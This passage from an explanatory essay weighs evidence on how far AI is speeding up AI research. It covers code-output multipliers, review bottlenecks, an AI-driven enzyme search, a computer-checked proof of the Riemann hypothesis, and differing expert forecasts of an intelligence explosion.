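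AI may also write more lines of code to do the same job. In METR's early trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. The table corrects the eightfold figure for this. It then applies the labour exponent of 0.55 that Tadepalli uses, with computing power fixed, and assumes that algorithms account for half of the growth in capabilities.

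| Quantity | Multiple of its value without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code per engineer | 8 |
| Code, corrected for extra lines | 4.4 |
| Output per researcher | 2.1 |
| Speed of algorithmic progress | 1.5 |
| Speed of progress in capabilities | 1.25 |

An eightfold increase in code thus speeds up progress by 25 percent. If algorithms account for 80 percent of the growth in capabilities, which would fit Kaplan's report that they account for most of it, progress speeds up by 40 percent. Kwa's own central estimate of the gain per researcher is somewhat higher, about 2.5-fold, and leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding.

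### What holds the work back

Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, as Amdahl's law would suggest. If engineers used to spend a tenth of their time reviewing code, reviewing eight times as much at the same pace would take 80 percent of their time. The company now also has Claude review every proposed change, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Code that passes automated tests still needs review. According to METR's *Notes*, open-source maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in a standard benchmark.

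Anthropic's staff also produce far more ideas and prototypes than the company can pursue, so choosing between them matters more. To test this kind of judgement, Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and had several models suggest a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice in 64 percent of cases. But on 127 moments when the researcher had made a good choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time.

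Experiments take time and computing power no matter how quickly AI writes the code. In a project that Anthropic published in April, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97 percent of it in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. However, the method didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models, where each test is much slower and more expensive.

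Anthropic's estimates of its overall pace have risen despite these limits. In April 2026, the company said that AI's contribution was "well short of" doubling the pace of progress. In August it said that AI was speeding up research significantly but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version of the August document, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Cotra notes that by November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

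In its outside assessment published that month, METR also found a factor of about two, but said it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3, so the difference between "not yet 2" and 1.97 is unimportant. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life".

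### A DNA search and a proof

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted to edit genes. A single agent would have needed more than two years to do the same work, which took about 20,000 agent-hours. Copying suits this task because each agent can search a different part of the data.

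But the system's function was still unknown in early October, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). To learn what an enzyme does, biologists usually have to make it and test it in the laboratory, and having more AI agents read databases wouldn't make the cells used in this work grow faster.

It is also unclear how much the agents did unaided. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told *The New York Times* that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them. If people did guide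 the search as Mestre suspects, the case is weak evidence that copies of Claude can decide what to look for, though it is still good evidence that they can search quickly.

In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

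The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading it at ten seconds a line would take more than 20 years of full-time work. Lean's community certified the proof the day after its release, following several independent checks. A 76,000-line version appeared within a week, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions by computer.

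Most sciences have nothing like Lean, which checks proofs by computer. A mathematician can state a problem exactly before anyone starts work on it, and a proof needs no equipment other than computers. Once people have confirmed that the Lean statement matches the conjecture, they don't need to trust whoever wrote the proof, or even understand it. A wrong attempt wastes only computing time, whereas a wrong idea in medicine can waste years of trials, so it makes sense to let AI try an enormous number of ideas in mathematics.

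AI research falls somewhere between the two. In one test that Anthropic repeats with each new model, Claude has to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. A computer can measure a program's speed almost at once, so progress on this test resembles progress in mathematics. It takes far longer to find out whether a new training method still works in a much larger model, or whether a model will behave well during months of use.

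### What experts expect

Surveys of AI researchers mostly predate these events, and the answers depend heavily on the question. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2018) reports a 2016 survey in which the median respondent saw a 10 percent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of reaching human level. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median respondent gave "about even" odds that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct. That question described AI doing nearly all research and making technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. A researcher could give both answers without contradiction, and neither question covers a takeoff lasting days or months.

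More recent forecasts differ mainly on the second premise of the difference argument, that AI takes over the work of improving AI. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), published a week before the Riemann proof appeared, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel had thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away, and the change was largely due to AI's rapid progress in mathematics. That progress is strong evidence about the parts of AI research that a computer can check, but weaker evidence about the rest.

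Two weeks later, in the debate *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Someone who expects people to be needed for that long should think an explosion before 2029 is unlikely, even if software would improve itself very quickly once people were no longer needed. Erdil may also doubt the fourth premise, that difficulty and bottlenecks don't cancel the gain, because the computer chess study Erdil co-wrote estimated returns to research below 1.

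Other forecasts fall between these two or come earlier than both. In a simple model that Kwa published in February 2026, AI does 99 percent of AI research and development around 2032. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data and projected near-full automation by the end of 2027. Anthropic thinks the most likely outcome is that AI does most of the work while people continue to choose research directions.

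Much of this disagreement is about how much those choices matter. Anthropic argues that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is work that Claude does well. A sceptic can accept this and still think that a few good decisions about what to scale determine how much the other work achieves. The experiments on research taste give this view some support.

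Cotra and Mowshowitz focus more on the fourth premise. They take the acceleration at Anthropic as evidence that AI already contributes a lot, and ask whether it will compound. Forecasters have little experience with this question, and recent predictions have been far off. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026. If METR's estimate is right, Greenblatt was badly wrong about a period of less than a year, despite being well informed.

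### Changes that arrived together

Experimenters can give an agent more time while keeping the model and the task the same, but they can't easily reproduce a company. Observation shows how the parts of research interact. Only observation of a working company revealed that review becomes a bottleneck, and METR's survey suggests that some of the time AI saves goes into projects that nobody would otherwise have started.

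However, observers can't tell which change caused the acceleration, because more copies, higher speed, more spending and better models all arrived together. For example, Kwa reports that code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the second quarter. Under the models used above, with fixed computing power and no correction for extra lines, these increases would make algorithmic progress 1.3, 1.6 and 1.8 times as fast. None of these speedups reaches the near-doubling that METR estimates.

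Cotra works backwards from that doubling and infers that AI may now multiply research labour about tenfold. This is close to the twelvefold gain some Anthropic staff report informally, but several times Kwa's estimate for the second quarter. AI may have helped with much more than coding, or improved very quickly over the summer. The company may also have given its researchers more computing power, as Tadepalli argues. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but that leaves open how much came from computing power for experiments. METR also thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

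The combined revenue of several companies can accelerate even if each company grows at a constant rate. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, observes that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic came to account for more of the total, the total's growth would have sped up even if both companies had kept growing at those rates.

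A company could separate the causes by varying them on purpose. For a few months, it could give some teams last year's model, limit others to one agent at a time, and hold a third group's computing budget fixed. Such a trial would probably be hard to run. Many of METR's developers didn't want to give up AI for half their tasks, and a company that believes AI is doubling its pace would have much more to lose.
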